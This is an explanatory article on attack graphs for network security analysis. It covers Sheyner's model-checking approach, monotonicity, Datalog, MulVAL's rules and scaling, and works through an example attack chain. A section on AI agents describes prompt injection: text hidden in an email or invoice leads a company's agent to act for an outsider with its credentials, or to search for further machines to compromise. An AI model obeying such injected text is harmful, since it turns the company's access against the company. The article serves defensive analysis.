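# Automated attack graphs for enterprise deployments of autonomous AI agents

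## What attack graphs and AI agents are

An attack graph shows the steps an attacker could take to reach a goal in a computer network, and what each step requires. Security teams want these graphs because their more familiar tool, the vulnerability scanner, checks machines one at a time. A scanner compares a computer's software and settings with a catalogue of known flaws and lists what to fix. But intruders combine flaws, such as a small weakness on one machine and a permissive setting on the next. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Phillips and Swiler objected that the scanners of the day worked through a "laundry list" of services and conditions and missed linked attacks that could do more harm than any single attack.

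Sheyner and colleagues described an attack on a network of two machines in a 2002 paper, which Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. A firewall separates the machines from the internet, and an intrusion detection system monitors traffic between the machines and the internet, raising an alarm when it recognises an attack. The intruder wants full control of the machine that holds a database, without setting off the alarm. The direct route includes a remote login across the monitored link, which the system would detect. So the intruder first takes over the other machine, using a stealthy variant of an attack, and reaches the database from there, because traffic inside the firewall isn't monitored. A scanner would report the flaws on each machine, but not the route between them.

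### What an analyst can learn from the graph

*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) defines an attack graph as a compact representation of all the paths through a system that end with the intruder's success. Each of these, called an attack path, is a chain of steps from the attacker's starting point to the goal. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) suggests that a tool could determine just two things: which machines an attacker can compromise from a given starting point, and the smallest set of exploits (techniques for taking advantage of a flaw) that makes the attacks on the important targets possible.

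Defenders mostly want to know which fixes would close every route. In the two-machine network, the intruder has four kinds of attack available, and blocking any one of three of them keeps the intruder from reaching the goal. Blocking the fourth, which has the stealthy variant, leaves a route open, but only one that sets off the alarm. In larger graphs, the smallest sufficient set of fixes is hard to find because the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast on every large case. Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, therefore convert it into a standard covering problem and use textbook approximations.

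Analysts can also change the model of the network and recompute the graph. Sheyner's team did this with invented detection probabilities: 0.8 for the attack on the first machine, 0.5 and 0.95 for the two steps that take the intruder from there to the database machine, and 0.2 for the last step, which gives full control of the database machine. The intruder's best plan has a 0.2 probability of succeeding undetected, because the alarm system can detect only the first break-in. Adding a monitor on the link between the machines cuts that probability to 0.025, while adding one on the database machine cuts it only to 0.16. Because the inputs are arbitrary, these figures don't apply to a real network, but the method lets analysts compare defenses, which a list of flaws does not.

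Such advice is only as good as the list of attack steps behind it, because a graph can show that a route is closed only against the steps that somebody has modelled. Lippmann and Ingols give an example from a tool that researchers at George Mason University built. According to the tool's analysis, removing a certain file-copying program from a web server would protect a machine behind it. Lippmann and Ingols point out that the graph left out many other ways for an attacker who controls a web server to bring in files.

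### Early graphs and their size

Before automatic tools existed, red teams, the specialists who attack an organisation's systems at its request, drew attack graphs by hand on large sheets of paper. This was slow and error-prone, and it became impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Phillips and Swiler, then at Sandia National Laboratories, designed a program to draw the graphs. They credited the basic idea of an attack graph to their colleague Fred Cohen.

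Their design takes three inputs: templates of known attacks broken into small steps, a file describing the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. The program matches the templates against the network, working backwards from the goal or forwards from the start. Each node of the graph is a stage of the attack and records which machines the attacker has reached, with what level of access, and what the attack has changed so far. Each edge is a single action, with a weight such as its probability of success.

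The weights allow any shortest-path algorithm to find the most likely attack. If the steps of a path succeed independently with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the whole path succeeds with probability $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k$. Maximizing this product is the same as minimizing the sum $-\log p_1 - \dots - \log p_k$, which is the path's length if step $i$ has length $-\log p_i$. Phillips and Swiler doubted that anyone could estimate the weights precisely, and recommended examining all the near-best paths together. Their work was more a design than a tool, and by their own account they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size, even from 10 or 20 templates.

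Sheyner and colleagues generated attack graphs with a model checker, a program that engineers use to verify circuits and protocols. A model checker takes a system's states, the possible moves between them, and a property that should always hold, then searches for a sequence of moves that violates the property. Here the states are conditions of the network, the moves are attack steps, and the property is something like "the intruder never gains full control of the database machine". Ritchey and Ammann had already applied a model checker to network security, but an ordinary one stops at the first violation and so returns only one attack path. Sheyner's team modified their model checker to return every such path. It finds the states that the attacker can reach from the start, discards those from which no violation can follow, and keeps every move between the remaining states. They proved that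 the resulting graph contains every attack in the model and no irrelevant states.

This method scales poorly because every node describes the entire network. Each yes-or-no variable in that description doubles the number of possible states, so $n$ variables allow $2^n$ states. The two-machine example needed 91 variables, which allow about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ states, though the attacker could bring about only 101 of them. In the larger test that Longstaff and Wing reprinted, which added two machines and four kinds of attack, the attack graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, later ran Sheyner's tool on a network of ten machines with five vulnerabilities each and got a graph of 10 million edges.

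Much of this bulk is repetition. Suppose an attacker can break into ten machines in any order. A graph of whole-network states needs a node for every set of compromised machines, or 1,024 nodes. It also contains 3,628,800 paths from the first node to the last, one for each order of the same ten break-ins.

### Monotonicity

*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann et al., 2002) proposed removing this repetition by assuming monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses an ability already gained. No attack step then spoils the conditions for another, so the analysis can ignore the order of steps and never has to reconsider an earlier result. A program can keep one list of abilities and add to it, instead of tracking combinations of abilities. In the example of ten machines, the list grows to ten entries. In general, if there are $n$ abilities that an attacker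 could gain, the list can grow at most $n$ times.

An attack may crash a service that the next step needs, in which case a monotonic analysis, which ignores such losses, predicts a path that would fail. Lippmann and Ingols note that the monotonic assumption also leaves out denial-of-service attacks, whose purpose is to make something unavailable, and the record of what an intruder changes along the way, such as a new password or a patched flaw, which investigators might later want to look for. Phillips and Swiler had earlier described an attacker who notices a user logging in to a remote machine, knocks the user's own computer offline, and takes over the session. An analyst can still model this as one step that yields access, but the model then omits the loss of the user's computer.

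Ou and colleagues argue that this simplification matters little, because almost every attack, monotonic or not, stems from how somebody configured the network, and the configuration can be described without the low-level detail. They report no case in their experience where the simplification caused a problem, though this is testimony rather than a measurement. Attack graphs can also now express some of what seemed impossible in 2005. *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols and Modern IT Networks* (Stan, Bitton and colleagues, 2019) represents denial of service as something an attacker can achieve, but the graphs still can't express the loss that follows from it. Ignoring losses tends to produce too many attack paths. For a defender, that is usually better than missing real ones, though false paths take time to investigate.

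Monotonicity made dependency graphs practical. In *Graph Models for Cybersecurity*, a survey of 70 graph models, Wachter (2023) distinguishes state-enumeration graphs, whose nodes are states of the whole network, from dependency graphs, whose nodes are single conditions that depend on one another. The logical attack graph of Ou and colleagues is a dependency graph whose nodes are single statements and the rule applications that connect them. Ou and colleagues write that Sheyner's graph shows "how the attack can happen", while theirs shows "why the attack can happen".

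### Datalog

To produce those statements a program needs a language for facts and for the rules that lead from some facts to others. The line of work that begins with MulVAL, an open-source tool first published in 2005, uses Datalog, a logic language in which new facts follow from given facts by if-then rules. Stan and colleagues illustrate it with this rule:

```
canAccessHost(H) :-
    logInService(H, Protocol, Port),
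    netAccess(H, Protocol, Port).
```

The head of the rule is to the left of `:-`, which means "if", and the body is to the right. Commas mean "and". Words that start with a capital letter, such as `H` and `Port`, are variables, which can stand for anything. Numbers and words that start with a lowercase letter are constants, which name particular things. The rule means that the attacker can access a machine H if H runs a login service on some protocol and port and if the attacker can reach H over the same protocol and port.

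A fact is a statement with no body, so it holds without conditions. Take two of them:

```
logInService(dbServer, tcp, 22).
netAccess(dbServer, tcp, 22).
```

The program looks for values of the variables that turn every condition in the body into a known fact. Here `H` = `dbServer`, `Protocol` = `tcp` and `Port` = `22` work, so the program adds the fact `canAccessHost(dbServer)`. A variable must keep the same value throughout the rule, so if the login service listened on port 22 and the attacker could reach only port 80, the program would not add this fact.

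New facts can satisfy the bodies of other rules, or of the same rule again, so the program applies the rules in rounds until a round adds no new facts. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2021) give a small example with numbered points and one-way connections between them. One rule puts into a set D every point with a direct connection from point 2. Another adds every point with a direct connection from a point already in D. D starts empty, then holds points 1 and 3 after the first round, points 1 to 4 after the second, and points 1 to 5 after the third. The fourth round adds nothing, so the program stops. If the points are machines and the connections are possible break-ins, the same procedure computes how far an intruder can spread.

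The process always ends because plain Datalog rules cannot create new constants. With $c$ constants, a statement with $k$ places can take at most $c^k$ forms, which grows far more slowly than $2^n$ when $k$ is small and fixed. Plain Datalog also never removes a fact it has derived. Monotonicity is therefore built into the language, and an analyst who writes attack steps as Datalog rules accepts that assumption and its drawbacks.

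### AI agents

Companies now run AI agents, which none of this early work considered. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to continue text, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. For an agent that handles a company's invoices, for example, developers write standing instructions that describe the job. The model itself only produces text, so ordinary software around it provides tools for tasks such as searching a mailbox, querying the purchasing database or preparing a payment. When the model requests a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing what to do next.

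Memory, credentials and communication with other agents also matter for security. Many agents have a memory, a store of notes or past conversations that the software feeds back to the model in later sessions, so text that arrives today can influence an action next month. The agent's tools need the credentials of an account, meaning its passwords and access keys, and the agent can do whatever that account can do. An agent may also send messages to other agents. For example, the invoice agent might pass a disputed bill to an agent that negotiates with suppliers and has its own tools and credentials.

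The typical weakness of such a system is prompt injection, in which someone places text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. The developers' instructions, the task and the contents of an incoming email all reach the model as text, and no mechanism reliably guarantees that it obeys only the first two. Anyone who can send the company an invoice can therefore give the model text that, if followed, makes the agent act for an outsider with the company's credentials. A scanner that checks software versions may miss this weakness because it can exist even when every program is fully patched.

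Developers respond with guardrails, which are checks on a model's inputs or outputs. One guardrail might filter incoming emails for text that looks like an instruction, and another might screen the payment requests the model produces. A firewall rule treats identical connections identically, but the same injected text may fail against an agent several times and then work. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack on a model works in a published test. Guardrails are awkward to represent in an attack graph because the Datalog rule above cannot express that an attack works only some of the time.

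Agents can enter an attack graph in two roles. In one, the agent is part of the network, like a server or a user account, and the analyst asks who can send it text and what its credentials would then give them access to. ATAG, a 2025 extension of MulVAL, represents multi-agent applications this way. In the other role, the agent is the attacker, and someone outside gives it a target and an intruder's tools. The rules of a logical attack graph usually specify what becomes possible once certain conditions hold, whoever is attacking, so replacing a human intruder with an AI agent need not change the graph. It may change which of the possible steps the attacker can carry out, and at what speed and cost. Phillips and Swiler's 1998 method provides for such differences in its attacker profile. One agent can also fill both roles, when an outsider hijacks a company's own agent by prompt injection and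 uses it to look for the next machine to attack.

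## Describing a network and deriving its attack graph

MulVAL, short for "multihost, multistage vulnerability analysis", takes a description of a network, applies a set of attack rules to it and derives everything an attacker could achieve there. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) presented the first version, written at Princeton University for Red Hat Linux machines. That version could print separate attack paths but not the complete logical attack graph, which came a year later.

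### Input facts

An analysis starts from input facts, which describe the network as it stands. In 2005 some of them came from scanners and databases, and others had to come from a person:

| What the fact describes | Example | Source in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw on a machine | `vulExists(webServer, 'CVE-2002-0392', httpd)` | OVAL scanner |
| The effect of the flaw | `vulProperty('CVE-2002-0392', remoteExploit, privEscalation)` | ICAT database |
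| A service on a machine | `networkService(webServer, httpd, tcp, 80, apache)` | Extended OVAL scanner |
| A permitted connection | `hacl(internet, webServer, tcp, 80)` | Firewall-management tool in the design, by hand in the tests |
| A user account | `hasAccount(sysAdmin, webServer, root)` | Administrator |
| The location of data | `dataBind(webPages, webServer, '/www')` | Administrator |
| The access policy | `allow(Everyone, read, webPages)` | Administrator |

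MulVAL needs two facts about every flaw. One is that the flaw exists on a certain machine. A scanner supplies this fact by running tests in the Open Vulnerability Assessment Language (OVAL), a standard format for such tests. Ou's (2005) dissertation on MulVAL, *A logic-programming approach to network security analysis*, gives the example of a flaw in Ethereal, a program for inspecting network traffic. The scanner reports the flaw if the machine runs Red Hat 9, has an Intel-type processor and has a copy of Ethereal older than a certain release.

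The other fact records what an attacker gains from the flaw. OVAL described this only in ordinary English, so MulVAL took it from ICAT, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology database that later became the National Vulnerability Database. ICAT classed a flaw as remote if an attacker could use it across a network, and as local if the attacker needed some access to the machine first. It also listed the flaw's consequences, which could be privilege escalation (the attacker gains rights on the machine), denial of service, loss of confidentiality or loss of integrity.

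The Princeton team extended the scanner to report which services listen for network traffic, on which port and under which user account. It gets most of this from ordinary Unix commands that list open ports, running processes and file permissions. To find client programs such as web browsers and mail readers, the scanner compares file names with a prepared list, so it misses any program not on the list.

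The permitted connections form the host access-control list, or HACL. Each entry allows one kind of traffic from one machine to another. The list describes only the combined effect of the firewalls and routers. In 2005, Ou and colleagues thought an administrator couldn't feasibly write all the entries by hand in a network whose addresses and rules keep changing, so they expected a tool called Smart Firewall to produce the list. For their tests, however, they built the network descriptions themselves.

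Connections still needed manual work a decade later. *Documentation for the MulVAL system* (Zhang and Ou, 2016) describes programs that convert reports from two scanners, OVAL and Nessus, into MulVAL's format. The programs list all machines in the same report as able to reach each other freely, and a user who knows better has to edit the list. If a firewall separates two machines and nobody corrects the list, the graph will show attack paths that do not exist. The HACL also cannot record forged sender addresses or the parts of the network that a message crosses, and an analyst would need to know those parts to find eavesdropping attacks.

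Administrators supply the rest. They specify who has an account where, which folders hold which data, who may read or change the data, and where attackers start, which is usually the internet. In Ou's dissertation, they also mark as `incompetent` any ordinary user who might open a dangerous web page. The input for a synthetic network of 2,000 machines came to 18,381 lines. In a real installation, the administrator would be responsible for 3,017 of them, nearly all about the location of data.

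### Interaction rules

The first version of MulVAL had 24 interaction rules, which describe general kinds of attack and ordinary behaviour of the operating system that an attacker can use. None of them mentions a particular flaw. The rule for attacking a server program across a network is, with some variables renamed:

```
execCode(Attacker, Host, User) :-
    malicious(Attacker),
    netAccess(Attacker, Host, Protocol, Port),
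    networkService(Host, Program, Protocol, Port, User),
    vulExists(Host, Flaw, Program),
    vulProperty(Flaw, remoteExploit, privEscalation).
```

The head, `execCode`, is the derived fact that the attacker can run any code on the host with a certain user's rights. The rule requires that the attacker can send traffic to a port on the host and that a program listening on that port has a flaw that gives a remote attacker new rights. The attacker then gets the program's rights. When someone discovers another flaw of this kind, the scanner and the database supply two new facts about it, and the rule does not change.

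Rules have to change when attackers or defenders adopt a new technique. Ou's example is privilege separation, in which a server program passes incoming traffic to a helper process that has almost no rights, so an attacker who takes over the helper gains little. Ou accounts for this by adding one condition to the rule, that the program doesn't use privilege separation, and the scanner has to check whether it does.

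A second rule, for multi-hop access, takes the attacker from one machine to the next:

```
netAccess(Attacker, Target, Protocol, Port) :-
    execCode(Attacker, Host, User),
    hacl(Host, Target, Protocol, Port).
```

An attacker who can run code on one machine can send traffic wherever the network lets that machine send it. If that traffic can reach a flawed service on another machine, the attacker can run code there too. Each rule's conclusion is a condition of the other, so the two can alternate for as long as there are permitted connections to machines with flawed services.

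Other rules cover what happens on a single machine. An attacker with some access can use a local flaw to gain the rights of a more powerful account, and an attacker who can run code as a user can open that user's files. An attacker who can change a program on the machine can turn it into a Trojan horse, a harmful program that looks like a legitimate one, and gain the rights of whoever runs it. The Princeton team also included rules for the Network File System (NFS), a way of sharing folders between machines, after system administrators told them that it had contributed to many intrusions.

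Many of the rules deliberately overestimate the attacker. The Trojan-horse rule applies to any folder the attacker can write to, even one that nobody would normally run programs from. Under another rule, an attacker with full control of a machine gets the passwords of everyone who has an account there. If an administrator has marked a user as incompetent, the attacker gets that user's password with no further condition. Ou acknowledges that such rules lead to false positives, which are predicted attacks that fail when tested. This keeps the rules simple, but the administrator has to judge whether a predicted attack is realistic.

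At the end of January 2005, OVAL had 202 accepted definitions for Red Hat Linux, and the rules from Ou and colleagues covered 169 of them, or 84%. They counted a flaw as covered if it allowed privilege escalation or caused only denial of service. The other 33 definitions concerned flaws that leak or alter information. The team left these out because ICAT didn't specify which information was at risk, and without this the rules can't be used to work out what the attacker learns or changes.

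The figure is generous in one respect, because every exploit rule listed at the end of Ou's dissertation requires privilege escalation, so a flaw that can only crash a program gives the attacker nothing further. The share also depends on the catalogue, and Ou put it at about 70% for the National Vulnerability Database as a whole. It reflects how flaws are classified and doesn't measure how often a predicted attack works.

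Researchers have since extended MulVAL with many more facts and rules. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) catalogues these extensions, and *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) describes a recent one.

### The web server example

The 2006 paper by Ou and colleagues illustrates the derivation on a small network. A firewall separates the internet from a web server, and another separates the web server from an internal network with a file server and a workstation. The file server keeps a folder, `/export`, with programs that the workstation runs, so administrators need to install each program only once. The workstation mounts this folder, which makes it appear to be on the workstation's own disk. The web server is also allowed to use the file server.

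Two programs have flaws that a remote attacker can use: `httpd`, which serves the web pages, and `mountd`, which handles requests to mount folders from the file server. The attacker starts on the internet and wants to run code on the workstation as root, the account with full control of a Unix machine. MulVAL gets there in eight rule applications:

| Step | Rule | Conditions, all of which must hold | What the attacker can now do |
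|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct network access | The attacker is on the internet; the firewall lets internet traffic through to port 80 of the web server | Send traffic to `httpd` |
| 2 | Remote exploit of a server program | Step 1; `httpd` listens on port 80 under the account `apache`; `httpd` has the flaw CVE-2002-0392 | Run code on the web server as `apache` |
| 3 | Multi-hop access | Step 2; the network lets the web server contact `mountd` on the file server | Send traffic to `mountd` |
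| 4 | Remote exploit of a server program | Step 3; `mountd` runs as root; `mountd` has the flaw CVE-2003-0252 | Run code on the file server as root |
| 5 | Code execution implies file access | Step 4; root may write to `/export` | Write to `/export` |
| 6 | NFS Shell | Step 2; the network lets the web server contact the NFS service on the file server; the file server grants the web server write access to `/export` | Write to `/export`, as in step 5 |
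| 7 | NFS semantics | Step 5 or step 6; the workstation mounts `/export` | Write to the shared programs on the workstation |
| 8 | Trojan-horse installation | Step 7 | Run code on the workstation as root |

Eight applications yield only seven derived facts because steps 5 and 6 produce the same one. Step 6 needs no flaw in any program on the file server. NFS authorizes requests mainly by the machine they come from, and a program called NFS Shell lets an attacker who controls the web server send their own requests. Step 7 works even though the workstation has read-only access to the shared folder, because the attacker changes the programs on the file server and the workstation then reads the changed versions.

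The input facts are the leaves of the graph. A rule application is an AND node because all its conditions must hold. Step 2, for example, requires access to port 80, a program listening there and a flaw in that program. A derived fact is an OR node because any one of the rule applications leading to it is enough. In this example, only write access to `/export` has more than one rule application leading to it.

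With these connectives, an analyst can write down exactly when the attack is possible. Let $w$ mean that the attacker can take over the web server, $m$ that the conditions for the `mountd` route hold, $s$ that the conditions for the NFS Shell route hold, and $h$ that the workstation mounts the folder. Then

$$\text{goal} \iff w \land (m \lor s) \land h.$$

If an administrator repairs `mountd`, $m$ becomes false and steps 4 and 5 fail. But $s$ is still true, so the attacker can still reach the workstation by writing to `/export` with NFS Shell. Repairing `httpd` makes $w$ false, which closes both routes because both start from the web server. The attacker can then only send traffic to port 80. Yet the flaws in `httpd` and `mountd` have the same label, remote with privilege escalation, and if anything `mountd` looks worse, since it runs as root and `httpd` does not.

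The formula can also be used to find fixes that don't involve a patch. Every route needs 5 of the 11 input facts in the example, the 4 behind $w$ and the 1 behind $h$. Some of these don't help a defender, who can't move the attacker off the internet and wouldn't want to close port 80 on a public web server. Of the other 6 facts, 4 belong to the `mountd` route and 2 to the NFS Shell route, so a defender who works with these has to remove one from each route. In 2005, Ou and colleagues proposed a fix for a nearly identical network: move the web pages from the file server to the web server, then block all connections from the web server's zone into the internal network. This cuts both routes between the web server and the file server. They ran MulVAL on the changed description and found no remaining violation of the access policy.

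### How the engine avoids endless loops

MulVAL runs its rules in XSB, a version of the logic language Prolog, of which Datalog is a subset. XSB works backwards from a question instead of applying the rules in rounds from the input facts. To determine whether the attacker can run code on the workstation, it looks for rules with that conclusion and turns their conditions into new questions, until it reaches input facts. This saves work because XSB never derives facts irrelevant to the question.

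But ordinary Prolog can loop forever on circular rules. To determine whether the attacker can run code on the workstation, it may try the Trojan-horse rule and check whether the attacker can change a program there. One way to change a program is to run code on the machine, so Prolog returns to the original question and repeats the same steps. Ou considered a ban on circular rules too restrictive and extremely hard to achieve, because real attacks work in both directions.

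XSB avoids the problem with tabling, which keeps a table of the questions it has met and the answers it has found. *XSB* (Swift and Warren, 2010) explains the method with three points, where one connection leads from point 1 to point 2 and another from point 2 to point 3. Under the first rule, Y is reachable from X if some point Z is reachable from X and a connection leads from Z to Y. Under the second, Y is reachable from X if a connection leads directly from X to Y. When asked which points are reachable from point 1, ordinary Prolog tries the first rule, which leads it back to the same question, so it never produces an answer.

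With tabling, the engine detects the repeated question and suspends that line of work. It then tries the other rule, finds that point 2 is reachable, and adds this to the table. The engine can now resume the suspended work. Since a connection leads from point 2 to point 3, it adds point 3 to the table as well. No connection leads out of point 3, so the engine has nothing left to try and marks the question as fully answered.

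With tabling, working backwards always ends for plain Datalog, as working in rounds does. Tabling also keeps the order of the rules from affecting the result, whereas in ordinary Prolog reordering them can cause an endless loop instead of a correct answer. Tables take up memory and time, so Ou's first version tabled only enough kinds of fact to prevent loops. According to the 2016 documentation, anyone who writes new rules should table every kind of derived fact.

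### From the derivation to a graph

A yes or no from the engine isn't yet a graph. To get one, Ou and colleagues have a program add one condition to the end of every interaction rule. The condition is always true, but when the engine reaches it, all the real conditions have been met, and the engine writes down which rule it used, what it concluded and from what. For step 6 of the example, such a record looks roughly like this:

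```
because('NFS shell',
    accessFile(attacker, fileServer, write, '/export'),
    [execCode(attacker, webServer, apache),
     hacl(webServer, fileServer, rpc, 100003),
     nfsExportInfo(fileServer, '/export', write, webServer)])
```

Tabling helps here too. XSB looks for all answers to a query rather than stopping at the first, so it goes through every possible derivation. The list of records, called the trace, therefore includes both ways of writing to `/export`.

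A second program then reads the trace one record at a time:

1. It creates a node for the rule application.
2. It looks for a node with the conclusion, creates one if there is none, and draws an edge from the conclusion to the rule application.
3. It does the same for each condition, with an edge from the rule application to the condition.

When the program reaches the record for step 6, nodes for "the attacker can write to `/export`" and "the attacker can run code on the web server" may already exist from other records. The program reuses them, so separate attack paths share parts of one graph. The 2005 version printed each path as a separate tree, which became unmanageable on a real network of 20 machines. The finished graph for the example has 7 nodes for derived facts, 8 for rule applications and 11 for input facts, with 26 edges.

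Formally, a logical attack graph consists of a set $N_r$ of rule applications, a set $N_p$ of input facts, a set $N_d$ of derived facts, a label for every node, a goal in $N_d$, and a set of edges

$$E \subset \big(N_r \times (N_p \cup N_d)\big) \cup (N_d \times N_r).$$

So every edge leads from a derived fact to a rule application or from a rule application to a fact. The definition also requires each rule application to use its rule correctly, meaning that the facts below it together imply the fact above it. A reader can therefore start at the goal and follow the reasons down to the configuration of particular machines.

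### Circular edges

Although the engine doesn't loop, its trace can contain cycles. One rule lets an attacker who can change programs on the workstation become root there, and another lets an attacker who is root there change programs. Once the attacker has either ability, both rules apply and the trace records both. The derived facts are still correct, because XSB accepts a fact only if some derivation leads back to input facts. But the graph now includes a circular explanation, in which the attacker can change programs because of root rights gained by changing programs. The 2006 drawing of the example omits such edges.

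A simple walk from the goal that deletes every edge leading back to a fact on the current path can remove real attack paths, because the order of the walk determines which edges it deletes. Suppose that fact A follows only from fact B, while B follows both from A and directly from input facts. The edge that derives B from A is useless, but the edge that derives A from B is A's only support. The walk deletes the useless edge if it reaches A first, but if it reaches B first, it deletes A's only support and the attack path through A is lost. If A and B both have independent support, both edges should stay.

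Ou and colleagues therefore proposed testing whether deriving B from A is useless by removing B from the graph and checking whether A still follows from the input facts. If it doesn't, A depends on B and can't be a reason for B. Testing a whole graph takes time at most proportional to the square of its size. The team had not yet programmed the test in 2006.

Their own example shows how easy it is to misjudge an edge. They call it meaningless to derive control of the file server from write access to `/export`, on the grounds that the attacker can get write access only by controlling the file server. But NFS Shell gives the attacker write access without that control. The attacker could then plant a Trojan horse and, if someone ran it on the file server, gain rights there that they didn't have before. The edge should therefore stay under the proposed test. It doesn't affect whether the attacker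 reaches the workstation, but it matters to anyone protecting the file server.

*Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) notes that treating each cycle as a single unit, the usual method in other kinds of graph, doesn't work properly for graphs with AND and OR nodes. In an ordinary graph, anyone who reaches one point of a cycle can reach all the others. With AND nodes this can fail, because the next step may also need a condition from outside the cycle.

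Circles are common in practice. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Mace and colleagues, 2020) reports circles in all three graphs that MulVAL produced for realistic test networks of 10, 15 and 15 machines, and describes the graphs as roughly 5% cyclic. The paper also shows how deleting an edge can remove a legitimate route. In a network with a web server and workstations, an attacker can take over a workstation when its user visits a malicious website, or take over the web server first and plant the malicious page there. Since a captured workstation can in turn be used to attack the web server, the graph has a circle that the attacker can enter at either machine. The edge from the web server's page to the workstation looks like a step backwards for an attacker who started at the workstation, but deleting it would remove the route of an attacker who started at the web server.

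Cycles become a serious problem when analysts attach probabilities to the graph, because a fact in a cycle would raise its own probability. Matthews and colleagues keep all the edges but change the calculation. When they compute the probability of a fact, they ignore any contribution that leads back through that fact. MulVAL has a "deep trimming" option that tidies the graph for display, but according to the 2016 documentation, it should not be used in production because it slows graph generation exponentially.

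### Checking the policy

MulVAL derives every ability the attacker could gain, and many of these are harmless or follow trivially from others. An attacker who is root on a machine can open every file on it, and nobody wants to read the whole list. The access policy serves as a filter. MulVAL first uses the facts about the location of data to translate access to files into access to data, and then applies this rule:

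```
policyViolation(Person, Access, Data) :-
    access(Person, Access, Data),
    not allow(Person, Access, Data).
```

Anything the policy doesn't explicitly allow counts as a violation. The check for violations uses `not`, which plain Datalog lacks, but it runs after the attack derivation and feeds nothing back into it, so the attacker still never loses an ability.

In 2005 Ou and colleagues tried this on their version of the web server network. The policy let everyone read the web pages, gave users full access to a project plan on the workstation, and gave the administrators access to everything. MulVAL reported three violations: the attacker could read the project plan, change it, and change the web pages. It didn't report that the attacker could read the web pages, because the policy allowed it. Administrators can also write more elaborate policies in Prolog. Ou gives the example of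 a law firm that bars employees from the documents of clients whose interests conflict with those of a client they represent. An administrator without a policy can instead ask MulVAL a question, such as which machines the attacker can gain root access to.

The team also used MulVAL on a small real network with about seven hundred users. They modelled only the machines that the system administrators managed, which were a web server, a file server and a workstation representing many identically configured machines. They left out hundreds of machines that users ran themselves. The scanner found four flaws on the workstation. Three were in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and one was in `libpng`, a library for displaying images. MulVAL reported that an outside attacker could use the `libpng` flaw to take over the workstation and access users' files.

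The kernel flaws were local, so an attacker needed access to the machine first, and the administrators trusted everyone who had it. After they patched `libpng`, which interrupted nobody's work, MulVAL reported no violation. Of the four flaws, only the one in `libpng` had needed urgent repair, so the administrators could leave the kernel alone and avoid restarting machines that often ran for months at a time.

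Ou's dissertation gives a somewhat different version. In it, the three machines are identical public servers of Princeton's computer science department, there is no data policy, and the question is whether an outsider can become root. An outsider can, by using two flaws. The attacker enters through `libpng` when a careless user opens a malicious page in the Mozilla browser, then becomes root through one of the kernel flaws. Patching either would break the path, and the administrators chose `libpng` because it came earlier and required no restart. Whether one or two of the four flaws mattered therefore depends on what the analyst wants to protect, but patching `libpng` was enough in both versions.

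The result also relies on the administrators' trust in their users. A malicious user among the seven hundred could have used the kernel flaws from the start to gain more rights. The administrators also learned little from MulVAL. According to Ou, the department's system administrator had looked at the same flaws, seen no urgency in the kernel ones and decided to patch `libpng` immediately, for the same reason shown in MulVAL's attack tree. Neither account reports that anyone tested the attack.

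## How computing time and graph size grow

MulVAL took 0.08 seconds to analyse a small real network at Princeton, which the team had modelled as three machines. A company may have thousands. For a network of $N$ machines, the time to derive the facts and the size of the graph grow roughly with $N^2$, which a computer can handle for thousands of machines. The number of attack paths through the graph can grow exponentially, and it can be enormous even when the graph is small.

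### Why the work grows with the square of the network

A derivation step applies one rule to one particular combination of facts, so the number of steps depends on how many ways there are to fill in the variables of the rules. Ou and colleagues found that the multi-hop rule, which takes the attacker from one machine to the next, allows the most combinations. Both its `Host` and its `Target` can stand for any machine, which gives at most $N^2$ pairs in a network of $N$ machines, or a million pairs for 1,000 machines. The other variables stand for things like accounts and ports, and a larger network doesn't have more of these per machine. The list of rules is also fixed, so the whole derivation takes at most some fixed multiple of $N^2$ steps. Adding a rule that ranged freely over three machines would raise the bound to $N^3$, or a billion combinations for 1,000 machines.

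Firewalls usually keep the number of steps below this upper limit. If each machine can contact only two neighbours, for example, there are $2N$ permitted pairs.

The graph's size has the same limit as the derivation. Each derivation step adds one rule application, with one edge from its conclusion and one to each of its conditions. If no rule has more than $m$ conditions, $D$ steps produce at most $(m+1)D$ edges. In a densely connected network, derived facts make up only a small part of the graph. For example, if 1,000 machines can all contact each other and each runs one flawed service, the graph has only 1,000 derived facts of the form "the attacker can reach this service". But each of these facts can be derived in up to 999 ways, one for every other machine the attacker might come from. Each way is a separate rule application and depends on its own input fact, the permitted connection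 between the two machines.

The running time is quadratic only if each step takes the same time regardless of network size, which is nearly true of XSB. The graph-building program looked up existing nodes in a table whose search time grows with the logarithm of its size, so the program's running time grows as $N^2 \log N$.

### Timings on simulated networks

Ou and colleagues timed the derivation in the first version of MulVAL on synthetic networks. About a third of the machines were web servers, a third file servers and a third workstations, with firewall rules like those at Princeton. A single machine took 0.08 seconds, which is presumably the fixed time needed to start the analysis. The last column below shows what the times would be if the remaining time grew with the square of the number of machines, calculated down from the measurement for 2,000 machines.

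| Machines | Measured time (seconds) | Time under quadratic growth (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 3.85 | 4.01 |
| 2,000 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

The measurements are within 8% of the quadratic curve. If the curve holds, analysing 20,000 machines would take about 26 minutes on a computer with enough memory. Collecting the input can take longer than analysing it. The scanner needed 236 seconds on one typical machine, although all machines can run it at the same time.

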